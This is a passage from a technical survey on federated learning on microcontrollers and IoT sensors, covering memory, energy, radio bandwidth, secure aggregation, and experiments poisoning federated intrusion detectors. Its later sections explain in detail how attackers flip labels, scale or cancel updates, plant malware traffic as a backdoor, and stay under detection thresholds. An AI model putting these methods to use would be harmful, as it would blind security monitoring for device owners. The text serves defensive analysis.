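A network by Ellis (2026), in *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller*, is small enough to count by hand. Ellis, a robotics teacher, trains it to distinguish a blank page, a cup and a pen in colour images of 64 × 64 pixels. An image consists of 12,288 numbers, and the layers turn it into 15,376, then 3,844, then 6,728 numbers and finally three scores. At 4 bytes per number, with one image in memory at a time, the device needs roughly the following:

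| What the device stores | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 20,595 parameters | 82 kB | 82 kB |
| Activations | 111 kB | 153 kB |
| Error signals on their way back through the layers | none | 104 kB |
| Gradients of the parameters | none | 82 kB |
| Adam's two running averages | none | 165 kB |
| Total | 193 kB | 586 kB |

Inference would fit into 256 kB of working memory, a common size for microcontrollers, but training needs more than twice as much. Ellis uses a board with 8 MB of additional memory. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent would save 165 kB, which is not enough to fit training into 256 kB. Developers therefore have to shrink the network or train only part of it.

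### Fitting training into 256 kB

*TinyFedTL* (Kopparapu and Lin, 2021) trained only the last layer of a 221,794-parameter network on an Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, a hobbyist board with 256 kB of working memory and 1 MB of flash storage. Kopparapu and Lin describe their system as the first federated learning on a microcontroller. The network's earlier layers, which were already trained and stayed fixed, turn each image into 256 numbers called features. The last layer has 514 parameters and uses these features to choose between two classes.

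Going over an image 20 times took 214 milliseconds, and the program used 210 kB of working memory. Sending the 514 parameters to a laptop through a serial cable took more than 30 seconds, and receiving them took just as long. The accuracy results come from simulations with a larger network, because the network that fit on the board learned poorly. In these simulations, accuracy fell as the number of devices grew.

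In *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found on eight image tasks that training only the last layer often gives low accuracy. They instead measured how much training each layer contributes to accuracy, then searched for the best selection of what to train within a memory limit. For a network with 43 convolutional layers, the search chose some or all of the weights in six layers, plus the biases (constants added to a layer's output) of the last 22. Their software also applies each gradient as soon as it is ready, so the device can then discard it. Together, these two methods cut peak memory by a factor of about 20.

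Lin and colleagues also stored parameters as 8-bit integers. This reduced average accuracy from 73.3% to 64.9%, but rescaling the gradients brought it back to 73.5%. In one test, they used 206 kB of memory to train a model that detects people in images, and it reached 89.1% accuracy. For another network, they report reducing memory use from 303 MB to 141 kB, but most of the 303 MB is overhead from PyTorch, the standard training software for large computers. Their work covers a single device and starts from a network already trained on a larger computer.

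*TinyReptile* (Ren, Anicic and Runkler, 2023) trained every layer on the same type of Arduino, but its network had only 1,153 parameters and learned to fit sine curves. Using one sample at a time and then deleting it reduced the memory for training from 10.7 kB to 4.8 kB. A round with 32 samples took 3.67 seconds, with 0.44 seconds spent on training and the rest on communication. The networks for spoken words and handwritten characters needed 437 kB and 667 kB, so they ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer.

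TinyReptile selects one participant per round and moves the shared model towards that participant's result. This suits sensors with unreliable connections because the server never has to wait for a group. But the server also has no other updates from that round to compare with, so taking a median gives no protection. A compromised sensor would control every round in which the server selects it, unless the server limits the size of the change.

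In *TIFeD*, Colombo, Falcetta and Roveri (2024) trained models using only integers and trained each layer independently, so a device can train and send just one layer. They simulated 128 devices that learned to classify pictures of clothing. Accuracy was 84% when each device trained all the trainable layers and 79% when each trained one. They did not run the method on a microcontroller.

Dividing the layers among devices also makes robust aggregation harder. In one simulation by Colombo and colleagues, eight devices train two layers, so each layer receives four updates. One compromised device is 12.5% of the fleet but supplies 25% of the updates for its layer. If two devices are compromised and the split is random, the chance that both train the same layer is 3/7. In that case they supply half of the layer's updates, which is more than any rule that only compares updates can tolerate.

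### How much energy training takes

Researchers often calculate the energy of training from a formula. *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems* (2026), a review of machine learning on microcontrollers, found five studies that did so, including one on federated learning among drones. *Energy-Efficient Quantized Federated Learning for Resource-constrained IoT devices* (2025) uses a typical formula for the training energy of one participant in one round:

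$$e = \beta\, C f^2\, d\, n\, I$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant for the hardware, $C$ is the number of processor cycles per bit, $f$ is the clock frequency, $d$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of bits per parameter and $I$ is the number of training steps.

Such calculations can be far off. *A Methodology to Assess Power Modeling in Energy-Aware Federated Learning* (2026) compared two power models for mobile devices. Training to 80% accuracy on one dataset took about 1,000 J according to one model and more than 5,000 J according to the other. The formula above also implies that halving the number of bits halves the energy, which is not always true on real processors. In *RockNet* (Gräfe, Mager and colleagues, 2025), storing Adam's running averages in 8 bits instead of 32 increased energy use by 26% because the processor had no hardware support for the format.

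Gräfe and colleagues worked with 20 wireless boards, each with a 64 MHz processor and 256 kB of memory. They recorded how long each board spent computing, communicating and sleeping, and multiplied these times by the average power for each activity. They compared two ways of training on three datasets:

| | Small network on one board | Larger model shared by 20 boards |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36–52% | 68–92% |
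| Training time | 4–8 minutes | 5–7.6 hours |
| Energy per board | 3–5 J | 119–231 J |

A coin cell stores roughly 2,400 J, so even the most expensive run would use only about a tenth of it. The method is not federated learning, however. Each board holds part of the model, and the boards exchange data and intermediate results. With 20 boards, communication used 82% of the energy. (Gräfe and colleagues also give 1.2 J for one training step across all 20 boards. This would mean about 0.35 W per board, while their totals imply an average of about 8 mW.)

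Ellis's board uses about 0.07 watt-hours, or 250 J, for a nine-minute run with roughly 90 images. This is about 50 times the energy used by the small network in the table, and Ellis's board has a faster processor that draws much more power.

None of these experiments measured the energy used in a complete federated round on a microcontroller, but we can estimate it roughly. The small network's figures imply that a board draws about 11 mW while computing, and Gräfe and colleagues report that sending or receiving takes about 3.7 times as much power. At these rates, the 0.44 seconds of training in a TinyReptile round would use 5 mJ, and the 3.23 seconds of communication would use about 130 mJ if done by radio. *RELIEF* (2026) measured the energy of each federated round, recording the power ten times a second, but it used Nvidia Jetson boards rated at 15 and 60 W. Even the 15 W rating is more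 than a thousand times the power a microcontroller draws while computing.

### Sending one update by radio

The cost of communication depends heavily on how often participants send updates. Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices*, calculated this for a 94 kB model that recognises network traffic from infected devices:

| | Several passes over the data before sending | Sending after every batch |
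|---|---|---|
| Transmissions per participant | 30 | 39,500 |
| Data sent per participant | 2.82 MB | 3.7 GB |
| Training steps per participant | 148,080 | 39,500 |
| Samples per step | 64 | 8 |

Each participant also receives as much data as it sends. The first method sends about 1,300 times less data but requires more computation. Rey and colleagues report 3.75 times as many training steps. But each of these steps uses eight times as many samples, so the participant processes 30 times as many samples in total.

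Their participants are base stations and access points with fast connections, which could manage either method. Many battery-powered sensors use LoRaWAN, a long-range, low-power radio standard whose limits vary by region. *Energy Overhead in Sensor Nodes* (Karic, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 222 bytes per message and 5.5 kilobits per second at the fast setting, and 51 bytes and 250 bits per second at the slowest setting, which has the longest range. A device must also transmit less than 1% of the time.

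A 94 kB update contains 752,000 bits. Sending it at the fast setting takes 424 messages and 137 seconds of transmission. If the sensor transmits 1% of the time, the update takes 3.8 hours to send. The table compares this with two radio standards that use mobile phone networks, at the maximum speeds that Karic and colleagues give.

| Radio | Messages per update | Time for one update | Time for 30 updates |
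|---|---|---|---|
| LTE-M, 1.1 Mbit/s | | 0.7 seconds | 21 seconds |
| NB-IoT, 160 kbit/s | | 5 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| LoRaWAN, fast setting | 424 | 3.8 hours | 4.7 days |
| LoRaWAN, slowest setting | 1,844 | 3.5 days | 104 days |

These are minimum times because they leave out message headers, lost messages and the model download. Sending an update after every batch would take at least 17 years at LoRaWAN's fast setting.

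Sending updates also drains the battery. If the transmitter draws 0.1 W, one update uses 14 J at the fast setting and 300 J at the slowest. Gräfe and colleagues needed only 3 to 5 J to train their small network from start to finish. They know of only one earlier system for distributed learning over an ultra-low-power radio. It used LoRa, the radio technology behind LoRaWAN, and its developers tested it with three devices.

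Many sensors would transmit less by sending their data to a nearby gateway than by sending model updates. Each sample in the work of Rey and colleagues consists of 115 numbers, or 460 bytes, so a 94 kB update is as large as 204 samples. Sending the samples would take less data for any sensor that collects fewer than 204 between rounds.

### How smaller updates restrict an attacker

A 94 kB model has about 23,500 parameters of 4 bytes each. Sending one byte per parameter instead would cut the time to send an update at LoRaWAN's fast setting from 3.8 hours to 57 minutes. Sending only the sign of each change, which needs one bit per parameter, would take 7 minutes. Sending only TinyFedTL's 514 last-layer parameters at full precision would take 5 minutes.

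Sending only signs also limits the size of false updates, as norm bounding does. In the earlier example of nine honest sensors and one that sends −50, the nine would send +1 and the attacker could send nothing lower than −1, so the mean would be 0.8 instead of −4.1.

However, some coarse formats do not give this protection. A common method sends 8-bit integers with a scale factor, and the server multiplies the two, so an attacker can choose an enormous scale factor. This method gives the protection only if the server fixes or caps the scale factor.

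Training only the last layer restricts what an attacker can change. In TinyFedTL, an attacker can alter 514 parameters instead of 221,794. Kopparapu and Lin noticed that only 16 of the 256 features were ever nonzero, which they regarded as a defect. A weight attached to a feature that is always zero has no effect on the error, so honest training doesn't change it. With two classes, honest updates can therefore change only 34 parameters (32 weights and two biases). A server with a list of these parameters could reject changes to the other 480.

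A backdoor trigger would also have to change at least one of those 16 features, since otherwise the last layer receives the same input with and without the trigger. But the restriction gives little protection against untargeted attacks, because an attacker who raises one of the two biases far enough makes the model give the same answer for every image.

Each participant can also save bandwidth by sending only the parameters that changed most. This causes problems for the median. If 10 of 100 sensors send a value for some parameter and the server counts the other 90 as zero, the median is zero even when all ten agree. The server could instead take the median of the ten values it received, but then an attacker with six sensors could outvote the honest sensors on a parameter that only five of them had sent. Lin and colleagues' method of selecting parameters would avoid this if the whole fleet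 used it, because every device would send the same parameters.

### Fewer samples and fewer honest updates

In Rey and colleagues' calculation, each participant has 79,000 training samples, which take up 36 MB, too much for a microcontroller with 1 MB of flash. The TinyFedTL program occupies 657 kB of flash, leaving room for about 700 such samples.

An update computed from 700 samples varies about ten times as much as one computed from 79,000, because variation shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, the rule behind the attack term of Yin and colleagues. A false update can therefore be about ten times as far from the average without looking unusual. A single round may use even fewer samples. Colombo and colleagues let each simulated device use 20 to 50 images per round, because more would not fit in a microcontroller's working memory.

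Limited storage makes it harder for a participant to lie about its sample count, which determines its weight in FedAvg. A server that knows a device's hardware could reject a claim of 79,000 stored samples. This check fails for devices that delete each sample after use, as in TinyReptile. An investigator would also find no training data to examine on such a device.

Without a deadline, the slowest participant determines how long a round takes, as *Federated Learning within Global Energy Budget over Heterogeneous Edge Accelerators* (2025) describes. Rey and colleagues set a deadline and leave out any participant that misses it. A device may also skip a round to save energy. *Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2025), a survey, covers methods in which each device decides at random whether to take part, with a probability that depends on its energy supply.

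An attacker who makes up an update does not need to train and can always answer in time. If the compromised share of the selected participants is $\alpha$ and a fraction $q$ of the honest ones finish, the attacker's share of the updates that arrive is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,q}.$$

With 10% of participants compromised, the attacker supplies 18% of the updates if half of the honest sensors finish, 36% if a fifth of them finish, and 50% if 11% of them finish.

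The survey also describes systems that wait until every device has enough energy. This would avoid leaving out honest sensors, but a single compromised sensor could stop training by falsely reporting a low battery.

Honest sensors in basements and remote places tend to drop out first, because they need the slowest radio setting and run down their batteries soonest. The model can then lose its only data on some conditions, as in the bridge experiment of Bandaru and colleagues.

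### The attacker can use a larger computer

An attacker who only falsifies readings faces all the sensor's limits, because the sensor's own software still computes the update. A model poisoner can instead compute a false update on a laptop or a rented server. An attacker who can copy the sensor's access keys can send this update without the sensor. If a security chip protects the keys, the attacker can still send the update through the sensor.

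Memory and processor speed therefore restrict honest devices but not this attacker. The attacker is bound only by limits that the server enforces, such as the number of parameters it accepts and the largest value each can have. The 1% limit on LoRaWAN transmissions is a rule for sharing the radio band, and an attacker with their own transmitter can ignore it.

The radio link restricts an attacker who has taken over many sensors remotely and can reach them only through LoRaWAN, because sending a separate 94 kB update to each of 1,000 sensors would take far too long. The attacker could instead send a short instruction, such as to reverse the sign of the honest update. A more careful attack requires a copy of the current model, which the attacker can get from a single compromised sensor because the server sends the same model to all of them.

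### What secure aggregation costs

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Usually, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose sensors A, B and C have updates of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. A and B share the mask 7, A and C share 4, and B and C share 12. A sends 0.9 + 7 + 4 = 11.9, B sends 1.0 − 7 + 12 = 6.0 and C sends 1.1 − 4 − 12 = −14.9. The sum is 3.0, the same as without masks. Real protocols draw masks from such a large range that a single masked number reveals nothing about the update.

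Masking an update takes considerable work for a small device. In a round with 100 participants, each needs 99 masks as long as its update. For a 94 kB model, that means generating 9.3 MB of random numbers. The participants can derive the masks from short shared keys, but each has to receive the public keys of the other 99. At 32 bytes each, those keys take 15 LoRaWAN messages at the fast setting. Newer versions reduce the work by having each participant share masks with only some of the others.

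Dropouts are harder to handle. If sensor C in the example fails to send its number, the masks it shares with A and B remain in the sum. Protocols handle this by distributing pieces of each participant's keys among the others, which can then help the server remove the leftover masks. But this requires several message exchanges within a round, so a sensor that sleeps most of the time and takes hours to send its update would slow down all the others.

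Masking also reduces the benefit of compression. Without masking, a sign takes one bit. With 100 participants, the total can be anything from 0 to 100, so each masked number needs seven bits. The time to send 23,500 parameters at LoRaWAN's fast setting rises from 7 minutes to 50. Worse, the server can no longer check that the number behind the mask is a sign, so an attacker can send any seven-bit number and regain much of the influence that the sign format took away.

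Robust aggregation rules such as the median and Krum need the individual updates, so they do not work with basic secure aggregation. In the example of nine honest sensors and one that sends −50, the server can recover only the total of −41, which would be the same if all ten sensors had sent −4.1. One compromise is to run secure aggregation separately in small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages, as in the bucketing method of Karimireddy and colleagues. Smaller groups give better protection against poisoning but less privacy.

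### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

Cryptography can restore some of the missing checks. *RoFL* (Burkhalter, Lycklama and colleagues, 2021) requires each participant to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the participant's update is no larger than a set limit and reveals nothing else about it. The server rejects participants whose proofs fail.

Proof that an update's size is within a set limit makes norm bounding possible under secure aggregation, but an attacker can still send the largest update allowed. The proof also does not show whether the update came from genuine readings.

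Some schemes that require devices to compute proofs encode each parameter separately as a point on an elliptic curve, which takes about 32 bytes. An update with 23,500 parameters then grows from 94 kB to 752 kB and takes 30 hours to send at LoRaWAN's fast setting. If the processor needs 10 milliseconds per point, the encoding takes about four minutes, and the sensor must then compute the proof. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2022), a later protocol, greatly reduces the data participants send, but they still have to compute the proofs.

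The attacker can compute the proofs on a faster machine. If the proofs take so long that honest sensors miss the deadline, the protection increases the attacker's share of the updates. Operators would therefore have to allow time for the proofs when they set the deadline.

### Moving training to the gateway

A gateway can avoid most of these limits. It usually has mains power and a fast connection. Even a Raspberry Pi completed a TinyReptile round in 3.45 seconds with the speech network, which was too large for the Arduino. The sensors only have to send their readings to the gateway, and the readings stay in the building. A 460-byte sample takes three LoRaWAN messages at the fast setting.

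Sending raw data works less well for images and sound. Karic and colleagues found that a device used 1.7 to 6.9 times as much energy to send these raw over a mobile network as to analyse them itself and send only the result. They couldn't test raw images or sound over LoRaWAN because its messages were too small.

Poisoning a gateway's data through one sensor is difficult. If 50 sensors contribute 700 samples each, the gateway trains on 35,000 samples, and its update has about one-seventh the random error of a single sensor's. A false update from another gateway would therefore be easier to recognise. The gateway can also compare raw readings from neighbouring sensors, which a distant server cannot do, and it has enough computing power for secure aggregation and validity proofs.

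But each gateway is a more valuable target. In a fleet of 10,000 sensors with 50 per gateway, an attacker who wants to control 10% of the update sources needs 1,000 sensors if training runs on the sensors, or 20 gateways if it runs on the gateways. If the attacker has to break into each machine separately, training on gateways makes the attack harder only if breaking into a gateway takes more than 50 times as much effort as breaking into a sensor.

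Self-spreading malware changes this calculation because the attacker does most of the work only once. Infecting 10% of the sensors compromises the same share as infecting 10% of the gateways, so the safer choice is whichever type of machine is less likely to be infected.

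## Poisoning experiments on IoT data and IoT devices

Most researchers who poison models trained on IoT data target intrusion detectors. Recordings of IoT traffic with and without malware are publicly available, and anyone who infects a camera would want the detector to miss the infection. Poisoned data affect the two types of intrusion detector very differently. Classifiers train on labelled examples of both normal and hostile traffic, while anomaly detectors train only on normal traffic and raise an alarm when something looks different.

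### One to three hostile participants among eight

Rey and colleagues trained detectors on N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from nine devices, including doorbells, a thermostat, a baby monitor and several security cameras. Eight participants each had the data from one device, and the remaining device was held out to test the detectors on an unfamiliar device. Each experiment held out every device in turn and repeated this five times, for a total of 45 runs.

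The poisoning tests used a classifier, with the share of hostile traffic set at 5%. The results are given as F1 scores, which combine the share of hostile traffic the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100%. A detector that never raises an alarm classifies 95% of the traffic correctly but scores 0%, and one that always raises an alarm scores about 10%.

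The hostile participants used three attacks:

- **Label flipping.** The participant swaps all its labels, so that normal traffic counts as hostile and vice versa, and then trains as usual. This is data poisoning.
- **Gradient factor.** The participant reverses its update and enlarges it. One attacker among eight multiplies by −15. The seven honest updates count +1 each, so the average factor is (7 − 15)/8 = −1 and the model learns backwards.
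- **Model cancelling.** The participant sends the current model multiplied by a negative number that makes all the parameters cancel out in the average. For one attacker among eight this number is −7. (For three attackers the paper prints −5/2, but its formula gives −5/3.)

With averaging, a single participant using the gradient-factor or cancelling attack consistently made the detector give the same answer for all traffic.

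The median did much better against these two attacks but was unreliable. With one label-flipping participant, its F1 score averaged about 90% over 45 runs, but the worst run scored 0%. Given that average, at most four runs could have scored 0%. With three label flippers, the average fell to about 14%, hardly better than a detector that flags everything. Rey and colleagues note that results varied widely with which device was hostile.

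The trimmed mean failed against model cancelling whenever there were more attackers than values trimmed at each end. Even when it trimmed enough values, a single label-flipping attacker could reduce its worst run to 0%. Resampling, the early form of bucketing, raised accuracy when all participants were honest but weakened protection against attacks.

These participants had little to gain from sharing a classifier. A classifier that one participant trained alone reached 98.6% accuracy on an unfamiliar device, and federated learning raised this to 99.4%. Federated learning helped anomaly detectors far more, cutting false alarms on an unfamiliar device from 40% of normal traffic to about 8%. Rey and colleagues poisoned only the classifier and left the anomaly detector for future work, so their results cover the case where an operator needs federated learning least.

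### Why averaging coped better with flipped labels

Plain averaging did better than the median and the trimmed mean against label flipping. Rey and colleagues don't explain this result, but their training method may explain it.

Each participant computed a gradient from one batch of 64 samples and sent it straight to the server. The average of eight such gradients equals the gradient of one batch of 512 samples, so one participant that flips labels has the same effect as wrong labels on an eighth of a pooled dataset.

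If a kind of hostile traffic is equally common at all eight participants and one of them flips its labels, the other seven push the model's estimated probability $p$ that the traffic is hostile towards 1, and the flipper pushes it towards 0. With the usual error function for classifiers, the pushes balance when $7(1-p) = p$, so $p$ settles at 7/8. With three label flippers, it settles at 5/8. Both values are above one half, so the detector still classifies the traffic correctly.

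The median would also work if the honest participants sent similar values, but their devices differ, and a parameter that is important for recognising attacks on a camera may hardly matter for a thermostat. Suppose five honest participants send −0.2, −0.1, 1, 2 and 3 for one parameter, and three label flippers each send −1. The honest average is 1.14. The average of all eight values is 0.34, which is too small but has the right sign. The median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth values in ascending order. The attackers' three values come first, so the fourth and fifth are the two lowest honest values, −0.2 and −0.1. The median is therefore −0.15, which moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

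Label flipping leaves an update at roughly its normal size, so a rule that removes extreme values does little against it. The rule still discards unusual updates from honest clients, whereas averaging keeps them and the attacker's influence stays at one-eighth.

This advantage disappears once the attacker can also change the update, as the gradient-factor results show.

### From eight participants to ten thousand

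Rey and colleagues argue that their results extend to much larger federations with the same percentage of attackers, up to 50%. This is correct for manipulated updates under averaging. If 1,250 of 10,000 participants are hostile, each still needs a factor of −15. A single attacker among 10,000 would need a factor of −19,999. This works in principle, but any limit on the size of updates would stop it.

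The claim is less useful for label flipping. One label flipper among 10,000 participants would mislabel 0.01% of the data. With eight participants, the smallest possible compromised share is 12.5%, so an experiment of that size cannot show whether the median or the average works better at 0.01%.

The worst runs may not be representative of larger fleets either. Almost every participant had a different device model, so one hostile participant could remove most of the federation's information about that model. In a fleet with a thousand devices of each model, evenly spread attackers would leave most devices of each model uncompromised, and results would probably vary less from run to run. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one model could still take over nearly every device of that model.

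The larger problem is that the participants are meant to be access points, with the cameras and doorbells behind them. An attacker who takes over 12.5% of the cameras controls only the traffic they send, so they cannot multiply an update by −15, or even flip labels if the access point does the labelling.

### Planting a backdoor from behind the gateway

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, tested how much an attacker can achieve with traffic alone. In the system they attacked, each home's router acts as a gateway and trains anomaly detectors on traffic from that home's devices. A central server averages the gateways' updates. The attacker controls devices in some homes but none of the gateways.

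A compromised device mixes malware traffic into its normal traffic while the gateway is collecting training data. The gateway treats everything it collects as normal, so the detection model gradually learns to accept the malware traffic and raises no alarm when the malware later attacks. This is a backdoor whose trigger is the malware's own traffic pattern.

The system trains a separate model for each type of device, so a home's only weather station supplies all the data that its gateway uses for the weather-station model. Normally, a sensor behind a gateway supplies only a small part of the gateway's training data. The attacker also needs a large share of only one product's devices, rather than of all IoT devices.

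However, the attacker must get past the detector already in use, which screens the training data and discards traffic it recognises as abnormal. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much malware traffic could go undetected by adding increasing amounts to 7,688 windows of traffic from five types of device. On average, the detector raised an alarm only when there were 37 malicious packets for every 100 normal ones. They describe the required injection as small, but at that level malware makes up more than a quarter of the traffic.

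They then simulated 100 gateways with traffic from a Netatmo weather station, giving each about 3,000 packets. With compromised devices behind 20 gateways and 35 malicious packets per 100 normal ones, the finished model classified all malware traffic as normal. It still classified all normal traffic correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed a problem. The attack also fully succeeded at every larger share of gateways they tried, but not when 5% or fewer had a compromised device.

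In the successful case, malicious packets made up only about 6.5% of the whole federation's training data. In the experiments of Rey and colleagues, averaging withstood a larger share of wrong labels because honest participants held the same kind of traffic with the right labels. An anomaly detector lacks this correction because the honest gateways' data contain no malware traffic, so their updates cannot train the model to treat such traffic as hostile.

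Nguyen and colleagues also tested two defences, this time with 25 compromised gateways out of 100:

- The server sorted the updates into two clusters and discarded the smaller one. This removed the attackers when they injected 30 malicious packets per 100 normal ones. At 20 per 100 their updates looked like honest ones, and the backdoor worked fully after three rounds.
- The server clipped large updates and added random noise to the model. The backdoor still worked fully after four rounds with at least 20 malicious packets per 100. The strongest noise caused false alarms on about 6% of normal traffic.

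The clustering method was meant to represent a family of published defences, including Krum, but the experiments did not test Krum, the median or the trimmed mean, so the result does not establish that those rules fail. The clipping result is easier to generalise. The clipping limit was based on the size of honest updates, and poisoned traffic produces updates of about that size, so clipping leaves the poisoned updates almost unchanged.

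### Spectrum sensors with both types of detector

*Studying the Robustness of Anti-adversarial Federated Learning Models Detecting Cyberattacks* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2022) compares a classifier and an anomaly detector on the same devices. These are sensors from ElectroSense, a network in which volunteers monitor radio signals with Raspberry Pi computers and cheap receivers. Malicious software on a sensor can falsify the radio measurements, for example by adding noise or replaying old data. The detector is designed to recognise this from the sensor's own behaviour, such as its processor, memory and file use.

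The researchers recorded 75 kinds of internal event on four real sensors, both during normal operation and while the sensors ran eight kinds of falsifying software. They then simulated federated training with 12 participants. Each participant received data from one of three sensors (a Raspberry Pi 3 and two versions of the Raspberry Pi 4), with four participants per sensor. The researchers used the fourth sensor only for testing.

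Up to a third of the participants were hostile. Some trained on corrupted data, passing off falsifying software as normal behaviour for the anomaly detector or flipping labels for the classifier. Others cancelled the model or sent random parameters. The server used averaging, the median, or a trimmed mean that dropped one or two values at each end.

| Hostile participants' method | Anomaly detector | Classifier |
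|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data | Averaging: F1 below 70% with one of 12 hostile, useless with four. The median did best. | Averaging: little effect. The trimmed mean did best, and the median did poorly. |
| Cancelling the model | Averaging withstood one attacker. The median still worked well with six of 18 hostile. | Averaging and trimming: F1 below 20% with three or more attackers. The median did better with four or more, but not well enough to use. |
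| Random parameters | The median did best and lost almost nothing. | Averaging was unstable. Trimming two values at each end did best. |

Corrupted data from a single participant badly damaged the anomaly detector under averaging but barely affected the classifier. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues explain that when a hostile participant flipped its labels, participants with other sensors still had correctly labelled examples of the same behaviour. The same explanation applies to the experiments above.

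The median was the best rule for the anomaly detector but often a poor one for the classifier. Only four of the 12 participants had a Raspberry Pi 3, which behaves differently from the Raspberry Pi 4, so the median tends to leave out their updates, as with the cold-store sensors in the earlier example. With the median, the classifier performed so badly on the Raspberry Pi 3 that its results there sometimes improved when a few participants were hostile.

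The same imbalance affects which compromised devices are most dangerous. With median aggregation, the anomaly detector kept F1 scores above 80% when all four Raspberry Pi 3 participants were hostile. A hostile Raspberry Pi 4 did more damage, probably because its poisoned update resembles the honest majority more closely. An attacker trying to influence a mixed fleet should therefore prefer its most common device.

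Attackers could also falsify the anomaly detector's threshold, which is the deviation from normal above which it should raise an alarm. Each participant reports a threshold, and the server drops those more than 1.5 standard deviations from their mean and adopts the largest one left. In the cancelling attack, hostile participants also reported random thresholds between a million and a billion, which would switch off the alarm.

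Two attackers can defeat this filter. Suppose 12 honest participants report thresholds close to zero, while the attackers report 100 million and 1 billion. The larger value inflates the standard deviation to about 257 million. The server drops that value but keeps the 100 million, because it lies only 0.08 standard deviations from the mean. This would explain why averaging withstood one attacker but not two. Runs that used the median withstood six attackers, so the server presumably combined the thresholds differently in those runs.

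Even when no participant poisoned the training, both detectors missed nearly all cases of two of the eight kinds of falsifying software. These two kinds replayed or repeated old data.

### Newer defences and the case for averaging

Work from 2026 confirms that a robust rule can do more harm than good when labels are wrong and data are uneven. In *SecureDyn-FL*, Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026) propose an intrusion detection system that tracks how each participant's updates behave over time. An auditor clusters the updates and rejects those too far from the expected pattern. Soomro and colleagues tested the system on N-BaIoT data with 20 simulated participants, all of which trained in every round.

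In one set-up, ten participants have only normal traffic and ten have only hostile traffic. The table gives the finished detector's accuracy. The fourth column shows the best result among three other published defences, ShieldFL, FLTrust and FL-Defender.

| Attack | Averaging | Trimmed mean | Best other defence | SecureDyn-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Label normal traffic as hostile | 98.6% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 96.0% |
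| Label hostile traffic as normal | 92.6% | 53.1% | 94.5% | 98.1% |
| Flip both labels | 83.9% | 48.0% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| Enlarge the update | 46.4% | 46.0% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| All attackers send the same model | 46.0% | 72.5% | 98.6% | 99.0% |

About 47% of the samples in the dataset are hostile, so a detector that flags everything is about 47% accurate. When attackers labelled normal traffic as hostile, all four defences, including the trimmed mean, ended up close to this accuracy and flagged every normal sample. Plain averaging's accuracy stayed at 98.6%, higher than SecureDyn-FL's.

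The split of the data helps to explain this. Suppose the ten participants with normal traffic send −1 for some parameter and the ten with hostile traffic send +1. If three of the normal group flip their labels, there are seven values of −1 and 13 of +1, with a mean of 0.3. Trimming five values at each end leaves two of −1 and eight of +1, which raises the mean to 0.6, and the median is 1. Heavier trimming exaggerates the majority more, until the participants with correctly labelled normal traffic have no influence.

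Soomro and colleagues attribute the success of averaging to dilution, since most participants were honest, but they do not state how many were hostile in that comparison. In a separate test where half of the participants were hostile, an undefended system classified 1.5% of the targeted samples correctly, compared with 99.5% for SecureDyn-FL. A hostile share of one half is beyond the theoretical limit for rules that only compare updates, but Soomro and colleagues assume that attackers neither work together nor adapt to the defence.

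The comparison with four other intrusion detection systems is also weaker than it looks, because its accuracy curves over the training rounds are synthetic. They were constructed to end at the final accuracies those systems' developers reported.

Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, starts from the observation that robust rules lower accuracy on uneven data even when they have little to defend against. FedTether is designed to behave exactly like FedAvg until an update looks clearly abnormal. The server computes the coordinate-wise median $m$ of all the updates and the squared distance of each update from it, $e_i = \lVert \Delta_i - m \rVert^2$. It then expresses each distance as a score $z_i$, which counts how far $e_i$ lies above the typical distance in units of the usual spread. The participant's weight in the average is multiplied by

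$$\gamma_i = \exp\!\big(-\beta \max(0,\ z_i - \tau)\big).$$

With the paper's settings, $\tau = 3$ and $\beta = 2$, an update with a score of 3 or less keeps its full weight. A score of 4 reduces the weight to 14%, and a score of 6 to 0.2%.

Although the paper is about IoT networks, its experiments use standard image datasets. The following results are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Three of the ten participants were hostile.

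| Aggregation rule | Small, hard-to-detect shift | Reversed update | Large random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 68% | 55% | 9% |
| Median | 49% | 47% | 71% |
| Trimmed mean | 59% | 47% | 10% |
| MultiKrum | 39% | 55% | 73% |
| Geometric median | 61% | 60% | 73% |
| FedTether | 69% | 60% | 72% |

FedAvg was better than the median by 19 percentage points against small shifts and worse by 62 points against noise. A study that tested only one of these attacks could therefore have recommended either rule, depending on the attack. FedTether did about as well as the best alternative against each attack, though its lead over FedAvg in the first column is far smaller than the variation between runs.

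When four of ten participants made small shifts, MultiKrum fell to 15% and the median to 32%, while FedTether kept 57%. Al-Masri also ran a federation of 50 participants, 15 of them hostile, in which the server selected 20 per round. FedAvg reached 61% and FedTether 60%, ahead of the trimmed mean (51%), the median (44%) and MultiKrum (23%).

Random selection makes that last test harder than the 30% share suggests. In about 1.4% of rounds, at least half of the 20 selected participants would be hostile. Over 25 rounds, the number used in the other CIFAR-10 tests, about 30% of runs would include at least one such round.

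None of the attackers knew about FedTether. An attacker who did could keep every update's score just below 3 and retain full weight. Al-Masri argues that such an update would do limited harm because it is no more extreme than an unusual honest participant's. But the limit widens as honest participants differ more, so it is least strict in fleets with very uneven data. Al-Masri leaves attackers who coordinate or adapt for future work.

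### How many hostile participants the experiments assume

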